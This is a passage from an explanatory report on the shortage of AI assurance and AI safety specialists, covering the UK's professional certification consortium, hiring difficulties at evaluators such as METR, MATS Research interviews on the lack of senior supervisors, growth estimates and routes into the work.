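The survey is nearly two years old and covers AI jobs of every kind. In a more recent survey, released in September 2026 by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, 35% of members called AI the single biggest skills gap. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that Emma Logan, the institute's deputy president, told a conference that one of the missing skills was the judgment to question what an AI system produces. Four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification, though BCS has an interest in that answer because it offers certificates of its own.

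### Building a profession of AI auditors

AI assurance needs an unusual mix of skills. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, lists technical knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry, and notes that one person does not naturally have them all. A firm can partly solve this by sending a team, since three people who each know one subject should be easier to find than one person who knows all three, though the client has to pay for the whole team.

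The UK government reported in its September 2025 roadmap that assurance firms had trouble finding people with the full mix of skills. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government considered certifying people, certifying the methods auditors use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two.

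The consortium that is to do this took nine months to set up. It launched in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), with BCS as chair and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leading a group of industry advisers. AI auditing, the most mature part of the field, will probably get the first certification scheme.

The consortium has divided its work into five strands, which BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out. Within a year it is due to produce:

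- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that auditors need from the companies they audit
- recommendations on data standards and on matching the British framework with those of other countries
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify its members or only register them

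On 28 September 2026 techUK held a meeting to review the roadmap's first year. The announcement, *One year on* (2026), described the code and the skills framework as "underway". It also listed problems that the roadmap was meant to solve, including unclear career paths, no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The government had planned to open the first round of an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but the September meeting was still due to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

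Two months later, Buckley (2026) called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" in the techUK announcement *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. Buckley also asked the government to support flexible certification pathways for people who work on responsible AI, so certification was still a request.

If the consortium finishes the skills framework on time, in June 2027, the government can then assess which courses are missing. If assessing and designing them takes a year and a course lasts another, the first graduates would look for work in the middle of 2029, almost four years after the roadmap identified the shortage. The delay would be longer if employers waited for certification.

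People can work in AI assurance without a certificate, and about 12,500 people in Britain already work in the field. Cybersecurity specialists, internal auditors and privacy lawyers can move across now, and the government wants the new scheme to build on their qualifications. A certificate would matter more to people changing careers, because employers could use it to judge applicants without relevant work experience. But it could also make entry more expensive, and its content could become outdated quickly. Some employers told Gardiner & Theobald that the formal qualifications in AI apprenticeships soon go out of date.

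### Many beginners and few supervisors

The strongest evidence of scarcity comes from organisations that test the most advanced AI models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, assesses models for their abilities and dangers and works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the summer of 2026 it had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, almost five times the median pay of an American software tester. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to become many times larger but could not find the people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Salaries of $500,000 can't fill posts as AI safety faces a talent shortage"), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports this from a Business Insider interview.

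An employer who offers half a million dollars is probably not paying too little, but higher pay is not the only way to attract these specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests new models before their release, has recruited top technical staff while paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Some specialists may accept less money for the chance to influence policy or work with unreleased models. But if the institute hires someone METR also wanted, the total number of specialists stays the same.

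MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that many talented junior researchers want to join the field, but that it has too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need little guidance, even when they have money for more staff.

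Employers who can't risk a hiring mistake also look for evidence that an application can't provide. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they knew, more than qualifications, interviews or publications. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, whatever they have learned. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes applying for short research jobs for several months, mostly without success.

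MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also provides fellowships, so it benefits if employers value them. According to the interviews, some larger organisations had people free to supervise newcomers but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount, a barrier unrelated to skills.

The field has still grown quickly. About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, according to a count based on organisations' staff pages and published research. Only some of them are evaluators. Doubling in three years means growing 26% a year, but the later count covers more organisations, and the trend fitted to it is only 21% a year. At those rates, the field would have had 725 to 755 people in 2026.

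Whether this is fast enough depends on demand. The table shows how long the field would take to catch up if employers wanted twice as many people as they have.

| Growth in the number of people | Demand stays level | Demand grows by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 3.6 years | more than 80 years |
| 26% a year | 3 years | 14 years |

The last column is an illustration, not a forecast, but the companies whose models need testing have been growing fast. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 roughly four years later. If demand for evaluators is growing at a similar rate, the shortage is widening even though the number of evaluators rises every year.

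### Ways into the work

For most people, the most likely way into this work is from a related job. In the British survey, 74% of organisations had hired someone into an AI role from a job that did not involve AI. Experienced people who were new to AI made up 35% of their AI staff, almost the same as graduates (36%). The share of organisations taking on apprentices rose from 3% in 2020 to 19% in 2025, but apprentices still made up only 3% of AI staff.

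This is encouraging for software testers, who already know how to design a test and report a fault, but it is less clear how many can get jobs at the best-known employers. MATS Research found that the leading AI companies mainly use their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because the work requires years of experience and knowledge of the company's systems. For research jobs, they may consider outsiders with particular expertise, such as evaluating language models.

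Fellowships give newcomers a few months of supervised work. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal website's list of programmes that are free or pay participants, most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But they recruit only once or twice a year, and many had closed applications for the coming winter by October 2026. Of three programmes the site had recently added by 4 November, two were for people who are already senior, one for established technical leaders and one for security professionals, and the third was for technical people moving into policy.

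| Route | Suits | Usual length | What is known about results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from another profession | Testers, data analysts, auditors | Mostly learning on the job | 35% of AI staff in the British survey | Gardiner & Theobald |
| Graduate entry | New graduates | A degree first | 36% of AI staff; much commoner in southern England | Gardiner & Theobald |
| Apprenticeship | People without a degree | Training alongside work | 3% of AI staff | Gardiner & Theobald |
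| AI safety fellowship | Newcomers able to do research | About three months | Employers use it to observe candidates; often too short to show who can work alone | MATS Research |
| Anthropic Residency | Established technical leaders | Six weeks to six months | New in autumn 2026 | cleverhack |

Subject experts have a quicker route. Companies that hire AI trainers rarely require a course, so a lawyer or doctor can start grading AI answers soon after passing an interview. But this experience may not lead to a permanent job. The employers MATS Research interviewed wanted people they had seen choose good research questions and work alone, and people who grade to someone else's instructions have little chance to show they can do either.

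Policy work may suit some experienced office workers better. An estimated 500 people worked on AI safety in non-technical roles such as policy in 2025, up from about 100 in 2022. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong applicants did not understand how government works. Former officials have that knowledge, but the field is far too small to employ many of them.

Location limits all these routes. Half of the organisations in the British survey were in Greater London. Graduates filled 53% of AI roles in southern England, including London, but only 5% elsewhere, though the 5% figure is based on fewer than 30 organisations.

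### Do AI tools help beginners learn?

The shortage of experienced people could close sooner than past growth suggests if AI tools helped beginners learn faster or helped supervisors guide more of them. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code at any hour takes over some of a supervisor's work. A junior researcher with AI agents can also run more experiments in a month, and so learn from more failures.

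Employers gave MATS Research a less hopeful account in late 2025. They said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. Senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and told the AI how to fix it, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. On this account, AI makes experience more valuable but doesn't help people gain it.

The same employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose research directions and manage AI systems. At the time of the interviews, they mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing programme. A beginner who trains for that job now may find that AI does much of it. In August 2026, the agents that outperformed people's ideas on ten well-understood safety faults were doing this kind of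 work.

Employers in other fields expect something similar. In the CIPD survey, 17% of employers that allow staff to use AI expected it to reduce their headcount. Employers thought clerical, junior managerial, professional and administrative jobs were the most likely to go. Cuts to these jobs would cause the loss of junior training that Catalini and colleagues fear, and displaced workers are leaving the same jobs.

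This evidence consists of employers' impressions and expectations. It shows how juniors perform with AI tools today, but not how much they learn from using them. To measure that, researchers would have to train similar beginners with and without AI and compare their judgement a few years later. The results would also depend on how the beginners used the tools, since finding the faults in AI-written code gives them practice at checking that they may not get if they only have to deliver the code.

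MATS Research's interviewees suggested several ways to give newcomers that practice and to prove they have had it. Fellows could work in large shared codebases like those of AI companies, where they would read and change other people's code. Mentors could write standard assessments of judgement, speed, communication and independence that employers could trust without having met the candidate. Some employers also proposed four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do. Employers would find more of the people who are already nearly ready this way, but they would have little time to teach anyone else.
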